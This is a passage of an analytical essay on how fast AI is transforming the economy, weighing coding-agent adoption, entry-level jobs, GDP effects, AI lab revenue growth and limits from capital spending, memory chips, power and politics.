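Usage in software supports the view that AI adoption need not take decades. Coding agents appeared in the first half of 2025, and by February 2026 between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects in *Agentic Much* (2026) showed signs of using them. But software is an easy case, because developers can adopt a tool without asking a regulator, and tests catch some of its mistakes. Radiology software has been available for longer and still mostly assists radiologists.

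Employment has changed less. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* cites a Stanford study in which entry-level software employment fell nearly 20% from late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. The pattern resembles iKang's, where AI took over work that juniors used to do. But that period starts about two years before AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code, so other causes probably contributed. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to check that forecast, and he has more recently said that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

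The best-known estimate of AI's effect on output is from the economist Jason Furman, who calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure measures what people produce with AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

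These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account but don't refute their opponents, since Todd, who expects fast progress, also predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens next, and revenue growth is one way to test their predictions. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year, or roughly 0.09% of a world economy of about $115 trillion. If their revenue keeps tripling every year, it will pass 1% of the world economy in late 2028 and 10% around the end of 2030. If it only doubles every year, it will pass 1% in early 2030.

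Revenue of 1% would be compatible with a transformation that takes decades, since customers may be moving money from other suppliers, but revenue of 10% would be very hard to reconcile with one. A forecaster who expects a slow transformation should therefore also expect revenue growth to fall sharply within the next few years.

### Money, chips and power

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated supply limits. OpenAI's 2018 trend line left out the limit on money, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament forecast spending on training as if money would soon run short. AI 2027 assumed that supply chains would hold, which was mostly right through 2025. Some forecasters expected limited computing budgets to slow the growth of time horizons, but that has not happened yet.

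The strain is now most visible in finance. Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter of 2026, its second such quarter in a row, and its shares fell 10% before the market opened. Ghosts in the Machine's *Google Sheds a Tenth of Itself Over $9BN Burn* (2026) contrasts this with Oracle, whose shares rose 11% when it promised to raise no more than $20 billion. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) describes strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alongside enormous spending, so demand is not the problem.

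Carey's 2018 method can put a rough date on this limit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on Fortune's October 2026 figures. If spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028, about 7% of US GDP. Forecasts that need computing power to grow at its recent pace beyond 2028 therefore depend on AI revenue rising fast enough to pay for it, or on chips getting cheaper more quickly.

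Memory chips are already scarce, but the shortage has affected other buyers first. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC estimates supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall about 14%. AI companies can outbid phone makers, so a forecast that the shortage would stop AI progress would have been too early, although the shortage still raises the cost of each new data centre.

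Power supply has so far kept up with an aggressive forecast. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projected that the largest AI computing cluster would need about one gigawatt in 2026 and ten in 2028. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of IT power. This gives little assurance about 2028, because power would have to grow about tenfold in two years.

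Political opposition is the hardest limit to model because it has no trend to extend. According to Ghosts in the Machine, data centres became a liability for candidates in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The dates in AI 2027 don't account for such opposition. Nardo lists questions that could decide how fast AI spreads, including whether job losses will cause a populist backlash and whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the chip supply.
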